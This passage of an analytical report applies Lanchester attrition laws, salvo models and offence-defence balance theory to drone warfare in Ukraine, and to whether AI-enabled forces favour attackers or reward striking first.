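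Other figures put the drones' share of casualties at about 80%. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), from a Ukrainian military news agency, attributes 302,000 Russian casualties to drones between January and late October 2026. Ukraine's General Staff counted about 381,000 Russian casualties from all causes in those ten months, based on totals in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*. The drones' share is therefore about 79%, though both numbers come from Ukrainian sources. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, with data to June 2026, cites estimates of over 90%. Turchin's *Empirically Testing Predictions of an Attrition Warfare Model* (2023) attributes more than 80% of casualties until autumn 2023 to artillery.

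Kyiv and Moscow each have reason to exaggerate the other's losses and hide their own. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* combines many reports in a statistical model and finds that both sides probably overestimate the enemy's losses. It also finds that Russian sources understate Russia's own losses, and that Russia has lost more people than Ukraine.

The figures for Ukrainian losses are the least reliable. CSIS thinks Russia probably suffered nearly eight casualties for each Ukrainian one in the first half of 2026, up from two or three for much of the war. With 30,000 to 34,000 Russian casualties a month, that ratio implies only about 4,000 Ukrainian ones. But multipolaritypod's *Formula developed by long-dead British polymath shows one side nearing defeat* gives Western estimates from February 2026 of 500 to 700 Ukrainian casualties a day, or 15,000 to 21,000 a month. At that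 rate, the ratio would be about 2:1 or lower.

### Slower advances and a wider danger zone

The table gives CSIS figures for the average speed of the main offensives. Defence Matters reports the three figures for Ukraine's offensives in 2022 and 2023.

| Offensive | Dates | Metres per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian, Kherson | Aug–Nov 2022 | 590 |
| Ukrainian, Kharkiv | Sept 2022 | 7,400 |
| Ukrainian, Robotyne | June–Aug 2023 | 90 |
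| Russian, Pokrovsk | Feb 2024–Jan 2026 | 70 |
| Russian, Kostiantynivka | Aug 2025–June 2026 | 50 |
| Russian, Sloviansk | Dec 2025–June 2026 | 90 |
| Ukrainian, Oleksandrivka | Jan–June 2026 | 90 |

Attacks had already slowed to 90 metres a day at Robotyne, when artillery still caused most casualties. Minefields and layers of fortifications stopped that offensive, so drones can't be the original reason for the slow pace. They may be one reason attacks haven't sped up since.

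Drones have made a much deeper area of the battlefield dangerous. CSIS describes a "kill zone" of about 20 to 40 kilometres in which any movement is difficult. Russia sends in groups of up to about six soldiers, who try to slip between Ukrainian positions. Ukraine usually doesn't send infantry into the zone on foot.

Russia took about 3,604 square kilometres in 2024 and 4,831 in 2025, according to CSIS figures in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine has slowed to a crawl*. In April and May 2026 it lost a net 400 or so. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, that Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres overall that month, but *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) reports that Ukraine won back 88 and that Russia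 had a net loss. Either figure is less than 0.1% of the territory Russia holds.

Ukraine's monthly count of Russian casualties rose to 54,400 in October and 68,104 in November, both records. By ISW's figures, Russia took or consolidated about 197 square kilometres in November, before subtracting ground it lost elsewhere. That is about 350 casualties per square kilometre, compared with fewer than 90 in the CSIS figures for 2025. The two casualty counts come from different organisations, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference.

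### Do losses rise with the enemy's numbers?

A side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers under the square law, on its own numbers under the logarithmic law, and on both under the linear law for unaimed fire.

The rise in Russian losses in late 2026 suggests that they depend partly on Russia's own numbers, or at least on how many soldiers it exposes. Losses grew by a quarter between October and November, and Ukraine is unlikely to have trained a quarter more drone crews in a month. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging*, links the increase to Russia attacking harder ahead of peace talks. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps told him that Russian commanders with deadlines couldn't call off failing attacks. The corps has an interest in making its enemy look incompetent, but its explanation fits the figures.

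Russian soldiers crossing the kill zone can rarely shoot at Ukrainian drone crews many kilometres away, so each extra group of six gives the crews more targets without adding much Russian fire. Ukraine's losses depend more on Russian drones, artillery and glide bombs than on the number of these soldiers. A soldier count is therefore a poor measure of a side's fire, as Pincombe and colleagues found for Kursk.

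When Russia attacked in fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on 13 November 2026, the number of soldiers Ukraine's drone forces counted as hit fell to 437, from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. The number of crews is unlikely to have changed much overnight. The 36% drop would be expected if finding targets takes up much of a crew's time, which pushes combat towards the linear law. But one foggy day isn't enough to establish this, because fog also makes drones harder to fly and hits harder to film.

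The loss-ratio formula from the historical battles gives a better clue when applied to Russia and Ukraine. multipolaritypod's article gives figures for February 2026 of 600,000 to 700,000 Russian soldiers in the theatre and 450,000 to 550,000 Ukrainians, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. At that ratio, even a full shift from the logarithmic law to the square law would reduce Russia's losses relative to Ukraine's by a factor of only 1.3², or about 1.7.

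So if CSIS is right that the ratio rose from between 2:1 and 3:1 to nearly 8:1, a higher exponent can't be the reason. Ukraine's effectiveness relative to Russia's must have roughly tripled, through better weapons, worse Russian tactics or both. This assumes that soldiers are the right thing to count. If drones are the right thing to count, and Ukraine's advantage in drones has grown, a higher exponent could still be part of the reason.

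### Has anyone fitted an attrition model to the war?

Several researchers have tried to test Lanchester's laws, but none of their models is a good test. Chung and Jeong (2024), in *Analyzing Russia–Ukraine War Patterns Based on Lanchester Model Using SINDy Algorithm*, used equipment losses from February 2022 to September 2023, which the website Oryx recorded from photographs and videos. They counted a tank as 40 points, an artillery piece as 20 and an armoured vehicle as 5, and used an algorithm to choose the terms of the equations.

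The algorithm dropped the product x·y, the mark of the linear law for unaimed fire, but this isn't evidence for the square law. Chung and Jeong didn't know how many weapons either side had, so they used each side's cumulative losses instead. They also let the coefficients take either sign, so a stronger enemy could cause fewer losses in their model. They split the war into six periods and fitted each separately, using up to 36 coefficients.

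The average error was about 2%, compared with 7% to 8% for a single set of coefficients. A cumulative total rises steadily in almost any war, so it is easy to fit closely, much as it was for Iwo Jima.

Turchin's model leaves out the size of both armies when calculating casualties. Each side's casualties are proportional to the ammunition the other side fires:

casualties per day = d × enemy shells fired per day

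The model also tracks weapons production, stocks and recruitment. To illustrate it, Turchin used rough figures of 5,000 Ukrainian and 20,000 Russian shells a day. With an estimated 75,000 Russian casualties over 15 months, that is one casualty for every 30 Ukrainian shells. At the same rate, Russian shells would have caused 300,000 Ukrainian casualties, four times Russia's total.

CSIS estimates the opposite, with two to three Russian casualties for every Ukrainian one for much of the war. If Russia fired four times as many shells but caused fewer than half as many casualties, Ukraine caused about ten times as many casualties per shell. A model that assumes equal effectiveness will fail badly if the difference is that large. Turchin did say that his early figures weren't a forecast and that a proper test had to wait for reliable data after the war.

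In his model, a country gives up when its losses pass a limit. He based this limit on battle deaths in earlier wars and put it at about 741,000 for Ukraine and three to four million for Russia. CSIS estimates that by June 2026 Ukraine had lost 125,000 to 150,000 dead and Russia 400,000 to 450,000, or about 19% of Ukraine's limit and 12% of Russia's. If more than about five Russian soldiers die for every Ukrainian soldier killed, Russia will approach its limit faster than Ukraine.

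In *Is Ukraine-Russia War Entering the End Game?* (2026), Turchin still expects Ukraine to lose, pointing to its growing trouble with recruitment. He admits that his model leaves out the shift to drones, but he thinks the shift matters less than people might imagine because only the casualty rate counts, whatever the weapon. That is true within his model, but if drones cause most of the casualties, he can no longer use shells to estimate the casualty rate.

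Warwick Powell, an Australian academic, forecast that Ukraine would collapse, but his forecast has already run into problems. In *Estimating Trajectories in Attritional Warfare*, he counts each soldier as one unit, each armoured vehicle as ten and each shell as 0.01. He assumes that Ukraine's daily losses are proportional to Russia's total units. Powell calls this "linear attrition", but it is the equation behind the square law. When Ukraine's strength falls to 73% of its starting level, the model multiplies its losses by 2.5. The predicted collapse therefore comes largely from a multiplier that Powell added to Lanchester's law.

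In May 2026 Powell predicted that Ukraine would reach this tipping point between July and September, after which Russian advances would accelerate to 5–10 kilometres a day. Instead, NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reported that ISW judged on 1 November that Russia had lost the initiative across the theatre. At the end of November, Jomini of the West thought it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength (*The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, 2026).

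Powell's latest date for a full collapse, early spring 2027, hasn't passed. But his range for Russian effectiveness alone makes his estimate of Ukrainian losses uncertain by a factor of two, and he doesn't list drones among his inputs.

*Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models* (2025) avoids such assumptions by predicting Russian losses from earlier Russian losses. But like the model by Liang and colleagues, it can't show how much difference extra troops make.

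To estimate the exponent, researchers would need daily counts, for each sector of the front, of the soldiers who entered the danger zone, the drones and shells each side launched, and the people and vehicles each side lost. They would also need to allow for weather and for commanders sending more troops where they expect a hard fight. Ukraine probably has much of this data in its strike records, though it knows less about Russian numbers.

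### Do the salvo equations fit?

Russia's long-range drone attacks are a more promising test of the salvo model. In early 2025, 2% to 3% of the Shahed-type drones Russia launched hit a target, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. The share rose to 9% in March and has been between 11.5% and 18.7% since April. Excluding decoys, it has been between 19.5% and 32.3%.

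A jump like this could happen even if the defence could still stop as many drones as before. If 2.5% of drones get through, the attack is about 1.03 times the defence's capacity, and if 15% get through, it is about 1.18 times. Attacks would have had to grow by only about 15% for the share getting through to rise sixfold.

But better Russian drones or tactics could have had the same effect. Comparing large attacks with small ones would settle the question, but monthly averages hide the differences between them. CSIS quotes Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, who compared the defence to a goalkeeper facing ten balls at once. He has an interest in asking for more interceptors, but he was describing the same limit as Hughes's equation.

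Iran launched thousands of drones and missiles in the first days of its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, according to Aviation Week's *Do F-47s And B-21s Have A Place In Drone-Filled Skies?* (2026). The United States often used a $1 million missile to stop a $20,000 drone, a cost ratio of 50 to one. In this opinion piece, aerospace executive Todd Tuthill argues that the Air Force still needs expensive aircraft.

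The war supports what the salvo model implies about interceptor stocks. CSIS estimates that American forces used up to about 1,850 Patriot interceptors. At two per target, that would be enough for up to about 925 targets, so other weapons must have dealt with most of the drones and missiles that the defenders stopped. But depleted stocks don't show that the defence had a threshold, because a defence that stops a fixed share of every attack would also run out of interceptors.

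### Is this a new kind of war?

Davis believes cheap drones have changed the character of war by making it deadly to gather troops. Kasapoğlu (2026), in *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine’s Drone Campaign*, goes further and describes a battle "dictated by algorithms". In his account, small units achieve far more than expected for their size because software links their drones, sensors and commanders.

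Others see continuity. Stephen Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that new technology hadn't revolutionised warfare in Ukraine, which fits his general view that how armies fight matters more than their equipment. CNAS reached a similar conclusion in February 2024. It found that drones mattered more for finding targets than for attacking them, and thought that even large numbers of small drones couldn't match artillery. Casualty figures since then suggest that the comparison with artillery is out of date.

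The main argument for continuity is that Russia's losses may reflect poor tactics more than new weapons. CSIS lists weak training, corruption, low morale and a failure to coordinate infantry with other forces among the likely reasons for those losses. Russian headquarters often send soldiers forward to draw fire and reveal Ukrainian positions, which would cause heavy casualties whatever weapons Ukraine used.

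But poor Russian tactics can't be the main reason for slow advances, because Ukraine's own offensive near Oleksandrivka in 2026 was no faster than Russia's towards Sloviansk. Poor tactics explain the loss ratio better. Russia's small groups spread out, as Biddle recommends, but drones still find many of them. This is consistent with his theory, because he thinks spreading out works only with cover and supporting fire, and Russian soldiers often lack both.

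In exercises in 2026, Ukrainian drone units faced better-trained opponents and quickly defeated front-line NATO armoured units, according to Dougherty's *Achieving Breakthrough* (2026). The reports he cites include a war game in Sweden and a drill in which organisers had to bring "dead" American vehicles back into play so that the drill could continue. He adds that Hezbollah has used similar drones to do serious damage to Israeli forces in Lebanon.

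These cases weaken the claim that drones work only against badly led Russian troops. But an exercise's results depend on the organisers' rules about which hits count, and troops usually can't jam or shell the other side as they would in war. The NATO units also faced experienced crews whose methods may have been new to them, so the units might do better a second time. To estimate the exponent, the organisers would have to repeat the exercise with different numbers of drones and vehicles.

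### How much of the change comes from AI?

AI probably had little to do with the first part of the change. In early 2024 CNAS found that people still piloted most drones and that both sides probably made limited use of AI. Davis wrote in December 2025 that, for most drones, a computer on the ground analyzed the video. People were therefore still flying most drones when drones overtook artillery as the main cause of casualties. In the budget formula, the main change was a fall in c, the cost of an accurate weapon.

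AI may have contributed more in 2026. CSIS attributes the rise in the loss ratio in large part to drones, including AI-enabled ones. One example is the Hornet, a one-way attack drone that costs about $6,000 and flies up to 150 kilometres. Its software searches live video for targets, uses shape, surface texture and heat to reject decoys, and guides the final attack. The drone doesn't need a satellite link, which Russia could jam. These features raise each drone's effectiveness (e) but don't require drones to coordinate.

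Other things changed in the months when the use of AI widened and the loss ratio rose. SpaceX restricted Russia's access to its Starlink satellite internet in early 2026, which probably made it harder for Russian commanders to control their troops. Ukraine also stepped up its attacks on supply lines. The timing is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the rise.

A fair test would compare AI-guided and manually flown drones of the same type, in the same sector and week, and would count the misses. Davis's figure of four million drones a year suggests about one confirmed hit for every five drones that Ukraine can build. This isn't a success rate, because some of those drones are scouts or bombers that fly many times. CNAS warns that videos can't give a success rate either, because almost all videos on social media show successful strikes.

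## Do larger autonomous forces favour the attacker or the defender?

If both sides keep adding autonomous weapons, the attacker will probably benefit first and the defender later. While the defender has too few weapons to cover every point on a front, the attacker can gather enough at one point to break through. Once the defender has enough weapons for every point, it can stop an attack of any size. But this pattern comes from a simple model that relies on surprise and on a limit to how many weapons can fight in one place, and drones may change both.

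Lanchester's laws don't show whether larger forces favour the attacker or the defender, because they describe only forces already in contact. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 under the square law, 600 of the 1,000 survive. If both armies double, 1,200 of the 2,000 survive, which is again 60%. Whatever the exponent n, doubling both armies multiplies each side's strength by 2^n, so the ratio of their strengths stays the same. The laws leave out the length of the border between the two countries, which doesn't grow with the armies.

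### How to measure the offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to succeed. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones described it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this definition assumes $6 million would also be just enough to beat $2 million. They think the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

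They therefore use a contest success function, a tool that economists use to study conflict. It gives the success S that an attacker can expect for any attacking investment A and defending investment D:

expected S = F(A, D)

Success can mean the area captured, the number of hits on a ship or the probability of winning, and investment can mean money or weapons. To find out whether growth favours the attacker, you can keep the ratio of A to D constant and see how S changes as both increase. You can also fix the success that the attacker needs and work out how large A must be for each D. (The advantage of striking first is a separate matter, which Garfinkel and Dafoe set aside.)

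### A model of breaking through

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its force evenly and has D/N units at each. No more than M units can fight usefully at one point, because a denser force gets in its own way and makes an easy target for artillery. The attacker puts M units at as many points as it can. It loses B units for each defending unit it destroys, so it needs more than B times the defenders' numbers at a point to break through. (Under the three-to-one rule, B would be 3.)

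The attacker has enough units for A/M points. At each one, M attackers meet D/N defenders and lose B·D/N of their own. The total force that breaks through is therefore

S = (A/M) × (M − B·D/N)

if A/M is a whole number no larger than N. If the second bracket is negative, nothing gets through.

Suppose there are ten points, the break-through ratio is 2 and the density limit is 1. With two units on each side, the defender has 0.2 units at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 0.6 through at each, for a total of 1.2. The table repeats this calculation for other force sizes. The last column gives the force an attacker needs to get exactly one unit through.

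| Defending force | Break-through by an equal force | Break-through by a force twice as large | Attackers needed to get 1 unit through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Impossible |

Growth helps the attacker at first. Getting one unit past two defending units takes 1.8 attacking units, even though the defender has a two-to-one advantage in each local fight. Getting one unit past four takes five. Once the defender has five units, it can put 0.5 at every point, enough to stop the most an attacker can concentrate there. In general, the defender can close the front once it has N·M/B units, and a larger attacking army then makes no difference.

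The attacker's early gains depend on how you measure success. The share of the attacking army that breaks through falls from 80% to 60%, then 40%, 20% and zero. The number that breaks through matters more if the attacker needs a certain force to seize a city or block a road, but the share may matter more if the attacker must then fight reserves that have also grown.

### Cost, effectiveness and the exponent

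If AI makes drones cheaper for both sides, each side can buy more, which corresponds to a lower row of the table. If AI instead makes everyone's drones twice as effective, the table stays the same, because the attacker still loses two units for each one it destroys.

Changing the exponent has a different effect. The model uses the linear law at each point. Suppose combat follows the square law instead, while two to one remains the break-even ratio and the defender still spreads its force evenly. If each side has a force of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the force that breaks through is then about 1.0, 1.8, 2.4, 2.4 or 0, respectively. The attacker gets more through than under the linear law and benefits from growth for longer, because a concentrated force loses fewer units under the square law. But the attacker still can't break through when each side's force reaches five.

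In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the effects of larger numbers are easier to predict than those of new kinds of weapon, because armies learn to use a new weapon partly by trial and error. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards the defender. Drones are a new kind of weapon and also allow larger forces, so the model can predict only part of their effect.

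### Troops per length of front

The idea is older than drones. In 1960 the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs a minimum number of troops for a given length of front, because with fewer the attacker can concentrate on weak points or gaps. In 1991 Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a model with several dozen parameters. In this model, adding forces to both sides helps the attacker take territory when forces are thin, but hinders the attacker above a certain density.

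Garfinkel and Dafoe give two examples from the Second World War. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap. In 1944 the Allies kept Germany uncertain about where they would land, so German troops had to guard many places. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every likely beach more easily, but the Allies might have struggled to land the extra troops, since one of their beaches was already congested. Both examples are plausible, but they rely on guesses about battles that never happened.

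The same pattern can arise without a front. Suppose a program has ten security flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds one, the attacker has on average 0.9 flaws that the defender hasn't found and fixed. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. AI that searches for flaws could therefore help attackers first and defenders later. The defender also benefits if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

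### Why drones may differ from missiles

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth in missile forces to keep favouring the attacker. Suppose each interceptor has a probability P of stopping its missile, and a missile that gets past has a probability Q of hitting. With A missiles and D interceptors shared equally among them, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, then 100 missiles produce an average of 30 hits and 1,000 produce 300. A warship can't survive ten times as many hits just because both sides have bought more missiles. The defender could keep the number of hits from growing only by surrounding the ship with an unbroken wall of interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible because the interceptors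 would interfere with one another.

Defensive drones might be able to form such a wall, because they can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several enemy drones in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think that growth in drone swarms could eventually favour the defender, though they consider this "far from certain". Much depends on whether the defending drones are reusable. An interceptor drone that destroys itself by ramming its target can't attack a second one, so it is more like a missile.

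The result could also change if drones are not the main defence against drones. Suppose the defender uses high-power microwaves, which CNAS (2025) recommends against swarms, and each weapon disables half of the drones still approaching a target. One weapon leaves 50 drones out of 100, two leave 50 out of 200, four leave 25 out of 400, and eight leave about three out of 800. In this case, growth on both sides strongly favours the defender, as long as every weapon can reach the whole swarm and the attacker hasn't found a way to shield its drones against microwaves.

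### Do the assumptions hold for drones?

The attacker's early advantage depends on surprise. In the example, a defender who knew where the attack was coming could stop an equal force every time. Even partial warning helps a lot. If each side has two units and the defender keeps 30% of its force as a reserve that reaches the attacked points in time, the breakthrough shrinks from 1.2 to 0.24. With three units on each side, nothing gets through.

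Sensors have probably made such warning more common. Kasapoğlu writes for the Hudson Institute that drones, satellite communications and sensors have made surprise much harder in Ukraine, and that massed forces risk destruction before they reach the fight. A reserve of drones can also fly to a threatened sector much faster than a tank division can drive there. This helps the defender unless the attacker can fool the sensors.

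A higher density limit, by contrast, favours the attacker. Small drones can attack from several heights and directions, so more of them may fit into one fight. If the limit, M, rises from 1 to 2, an attacker with four units against four gets 2.4 through instead of 0.8, and the defender needs ten units instead of five to close the front. The attacker benefits because it concentrates its force, while the defender is spread too thinly to reach even the old limit. But drones can still crowd each other out, as the tightly packed defenders did in the West Point simulation.

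The defender's local advantage may also be smaller in the air, because a hovering drone usually lacks the cover that a trench gives a soldier. If B falls from 2 to 1, the front again closes at ten units instead of five. If it falls below 1, the front never closes. B could fall that low, since the attackers beat an equal number of identically armed defenders in one of Clark and colleagues' simulations, though better tactics might have saved the defenders.

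Real fronts aren't uniform either. If rivers and forests block four of the ten points, a defender who knows this can hold the rest with three units. Drones can fly over many of these obstacles and strike targets far behind the front, which the defender must also guard. Cavalry also used to raid behind the front. *Achtung Swarm* recounts how 3,500 Confederate cavalry destroyed the Union general Ulysses Grant's main supply depot at Holly Springs during the American Civil War. Grant lost his supply lines and had to fall back temporarily to Memphis.

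### Can swarms restore the attack?

In the CSIS report *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) accepts that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to concentrate forces, but argues that drone swarms can make attacks viable again if armies have a clear concept for using them.

*Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative* (Jensen, 2023), an earlier article about a Pentagon plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, explains how this might work. Jensen, a self-described "shameless swarming enthusiast", wants swarms to strike second. Decoys and cheap drones first provoke the defender into revealing its positions and moving its forces, and the rest of the swarm then attacks the gaps. In the example with a 30% reserve, decoys that lure the reserve to the wrong place raise the break-through from 0.24 to 1.44, more than the 1.2 the attacker would get if the defender had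 kept no reserve. In the model's terms, Jensen's argument implies that an attacker may still be able to open a front that looks closed.

Jensen suggested giving each small Ukrainian assault team 30 large drones, which would together cost $3 million, about as much as one Bradley infantry fighting vehicle. Ukraine has built millions of drones since then, yet its 2026 offensive near Oleksandrivka advanced only about 90 metres a day. This counts against the idea that drones alone can make attacks succeed again. It is weaker evidence against Jensen's proposal, because that requires coordinated waves of drones alongside ground attacks, and people still flew most of Ukraine's drones one at a time. Jensen also notes that computing has become much cheaper but the energy needed to carry weapons a long way has not. Swarms may therefore need launch sites or carrier aircraft near the front, which the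 enemy can also attack.

Dougherty doubts that more drone strikes will be enough to break the stalemate. American military leaders plan to use massed drones to clear a path for armoured vehicles, and he compares this to the huge artillery barrages of the First World War, which in his view made the stalemate worse. He instead wants a new kind of unit of uncrewed vehicles that manoeuvre like ground forces but fly just above the ground. On this view, the front is already closed to tanks and infantry, and more of the same drones would only strengthen the stalemate. The new vehicles might reopen the front by crossing terrain that blocks tanks, which would raise N.

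But a defender can buy the same flying vehicles, and an army still has to hold the ground it takes. The Modern War Institute's *Aerial Drones Change How Wars Are Fought* argues that jamming, camouflage and other measures against drones let a smaller, technically skilled military defend itself well but not seize territory. The article suggests using ground robots for that task.

Some scholars reject the idea that swarms favour the attacker at all, arguing that enthusiasts overestimate what autonomous swarms can do and underestimate how much they depend on other weapons. An article in War on the Rocks found "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere", and doesn't count a hundred drones under one operator as a swarm, but Fink and Westlake write that Ukraine already uses swarm systems. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a swarm. The largest coordinated groups in Ukraine have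 only about 25 drones. If growth does help attackers first, swarms that small may still be at the stage where it helps them. The front as a whole may be much further along, because mines, artillery and separately piloted drones also defend it.

### Does the drone always get through?

In air warfare, the best evidence against an attacker's advantage concerns large drones. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied armed drones weighing more than 600 kg. Many writers had assumed that such drones could evade air defences because they are fairly small, slow and low-flying. Calcara and colleagues checked each reason against research on radar and air defence.

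Small size helps a drone avoid radar less than one might expect. A radar's detection range is proportional to the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects its signal, so a drone that reflects a sixteenth as much can still be detected at half the distance. Slow speed helps only because radars often filter out slow objects, and operators can change the filters. Flying low hides a drone behind the horizon, but raising the radar extends its line of sight. Over flat ground, a radar at a height of 10 metres has a line of sight to a drone flying at 100 metres from up to about 54 km away. For a radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres, that distance is about 430 km.

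Calcara and colleagues concluded that these drones had no systematic advantage over countries with modern, integrated air defences. They made no firm prediction about the next generation, but noted that better sensors and machine learning will improve air defences as well as drones. In the model's terms, modern, integrated defences close a country's airspace to a few large drones, but countries without such defences still have gaps.

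The study's conclusion doesn't extend to small drones, which it left out because their short range and light payloads limited them to tactical effects. That reason looks weaker now that small drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. Russia's Shahed-type drones, which weigh about 200 kg, also fall below the study's weight limit, and they attack in much larger numbers than the drones it covered. In most months since spring 2025, more than a tenth of them have hit a target, so Ukraine's airspace is not closed to them. Ukraine may therefore be at two stages at once, with a front line nearly closed to ground attacks, and cities and power stations still open to attack from the air.

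## Would AI-enabled forces reward striking first and weaken deterrence?

AI-enabled forces would reward striking first if one attack could destroy much of the enemy's force before it fired back. They would discourage a first strike if they consisted mainly of cheap weapons spread across many places. A surprise attack is worth more under Lanchester's square law than under his linear law, and it can be worth far more in the salvo model than under either. Nuclear weapons limit how far this applies to the United States and China, because even a very successful first strike could leave the enemy able to destroy cities.

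Deterrence means persuading an enemy not to attack. Around 1960 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial convinces the enemy that an attack would fail, for example because the defender has enough missiles to sink an invasion fleet. Deterrence by punishment threatens to retaliate even if the attack succeeds, for example by bombing the enemy's cities.

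The first-strike advantage is what a side gains by attacking first instead of letting the enemy do so. If this advantage is small, a crisis is fairly stable, because neither side has much reason to attack out of fear that the other is about to.

### What is a surprise attack worth?

Suppose two equally good forces of 100 units face each other. In an open fight to the finish, they destroy each other under both the linear and the square law. Now suppose one side first destroys 20 enemy units in a surprise attack and loses nothing. It then fights 100 against 80 and ends with √(100² − 80²) = 60 units under the square law or 20 under the linear law. Under the logarithmic law, both sides keep losing the same percentage, so the attacker gains no advantage beyond the 20 units it destroyed by surprise.

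Even a small surprise is valuable under the square law. Suppose two equally effective forces have 100 units each, and one destroys a single enemy unit before the battle. If they then fight until one side is gone, the attacker has about 14 survivors under the square law and one under the linear law. Without the surprise, it would have none under either law. But few battles continue until one side is gone. If the surprise attack instead destroys 20 units and the defender gives up after losing another 16, a fifth of its remaining force, the attacker loses about 12 units under the square law and 16 under the linear law.

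The salvo model can give the side that fires first a much larger advantage. Suppose each side has 100 units, and each unit can fire two good missiles per salvo, intercept one, and is out of action after two hits. One side fires first. Of its 200 missiles, 100 get through and disable 50 units. The other 50 units fire back with 100 missiles, and the attacker intercepts them all. Its second salvo disables the rest, so the attacker wins without losing a unit. If both sides had fired at the same time, each would have lost half its force in the first exchange.

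When the two forces are equal, the reply fails completely if each unit fires more good missiles than it can intercept and at least as many as it takes to disable one enemy unit. If disabling a unit takes four hits instead of two, the first salvo disables only 25 units, and the reply disables about 12. If each unit can intercept two missiles, the first salvo disables none. Protection and interceptors therefore make a crisis more stable, provided both sides have them.

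### When does fear justify attacking?

A government that wants peace may still attack if it expects the enemy to attack first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. To see how this fear depends on the combat model, suppose a government cares only about how many of its 100 units survive. It keeps all of them if there is peace and loses all of them if the enemy strikes first. If the chance of an enemy attack is q, waiting preserves 100 × (1 − q) units on average.

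| | Units left after striking first | Chance of enemy attack above which striking first preserves more units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear law, 5 enemy units destroyed by surprise | 5 | 95% |
| Linear law, 20 destroyed | 20 | 80% |
| Square law, 5 destroyed | 31 | 69% |
| Square law, 20 destroyed | 60 | 40% |
| Salvo example | 100 | 0% |

Real governments also care about lives, money and allies, so they should need more convincing than this before striking first. But the differences between the table's rows show why the same warning could be harmless in one kind of confrontation and start a war in another.

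Suppose that on any day of a crisis there is a 1% chance that the enemy is about to attack. A warning system detects 99% of real preparations and gives a false alarm on 2% of other days. When it gives an alarm, the chance that an attack is coming is one in three. That is too low to justify striking first in any of the Lanchester cases, but high enough to justify it in the salvo example.

If a second, independent system of the same quality also gives an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises to about 96%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The main danger of automating a response is that it may start before anyone has checked the second system. Fast weapons increase the pressure to skip that check, because a commander who waits could lose the force meant to retaliate.

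### Can one blow destroy a drone force?

Cheap weapons are poor targets for a first strike if they are far apart. Suppose each side has 100 one-way attack drones, and each drone has a 50% chance of destroying what it attacks. If every enemy drone is in a different place, an attacker who knows all the locations and launches 50 drones destroys 25. It then has 50 left against the enemy's 75, so striking first has made it weaker.

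If the enemy instead keeps its drones in ten trucks with ten drones each, the attacker can send two drones at each truck. These 20 drones destroy an average of 75 enemy drones, leaving 80 against 25. Cold War planners had the same problem with missiles that carried several nuclear warheads, because one hit could destroy every warhead on a missile. How an army stores its drones may therefore matter as much for crisis stability as how many it has.

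Expensive aircraft and ships are more tempting targets. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack Russian bombers at airfields deep inside Russia. Cheap drones can make such attacks possible for countries that could not afford enough bombers or cruise missiles.

Fast replacement also reduces the value of surprise. If the defender in the first example replaces 15 of its 20 lost units before the main battle, the attacker's survivors fall from 60 to 31 under the square law and from 20 to 5 under the linear law. At four million drones a year, Ukraine can build about 11,000 a day, while a warship usually takes years to build. Replacement helps only if the factories and roads survive and the defender can hold out until the new drones arrive.

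Hidden reserves help too, but in the salvo example the attacker can intercept 100 missiles, so more than 50 reserve units have to survive before any of their missiles get through. Dispersal can weaken a force under the square law, and it gives no protection against a cyberattack or software fault that disables every drone at once.

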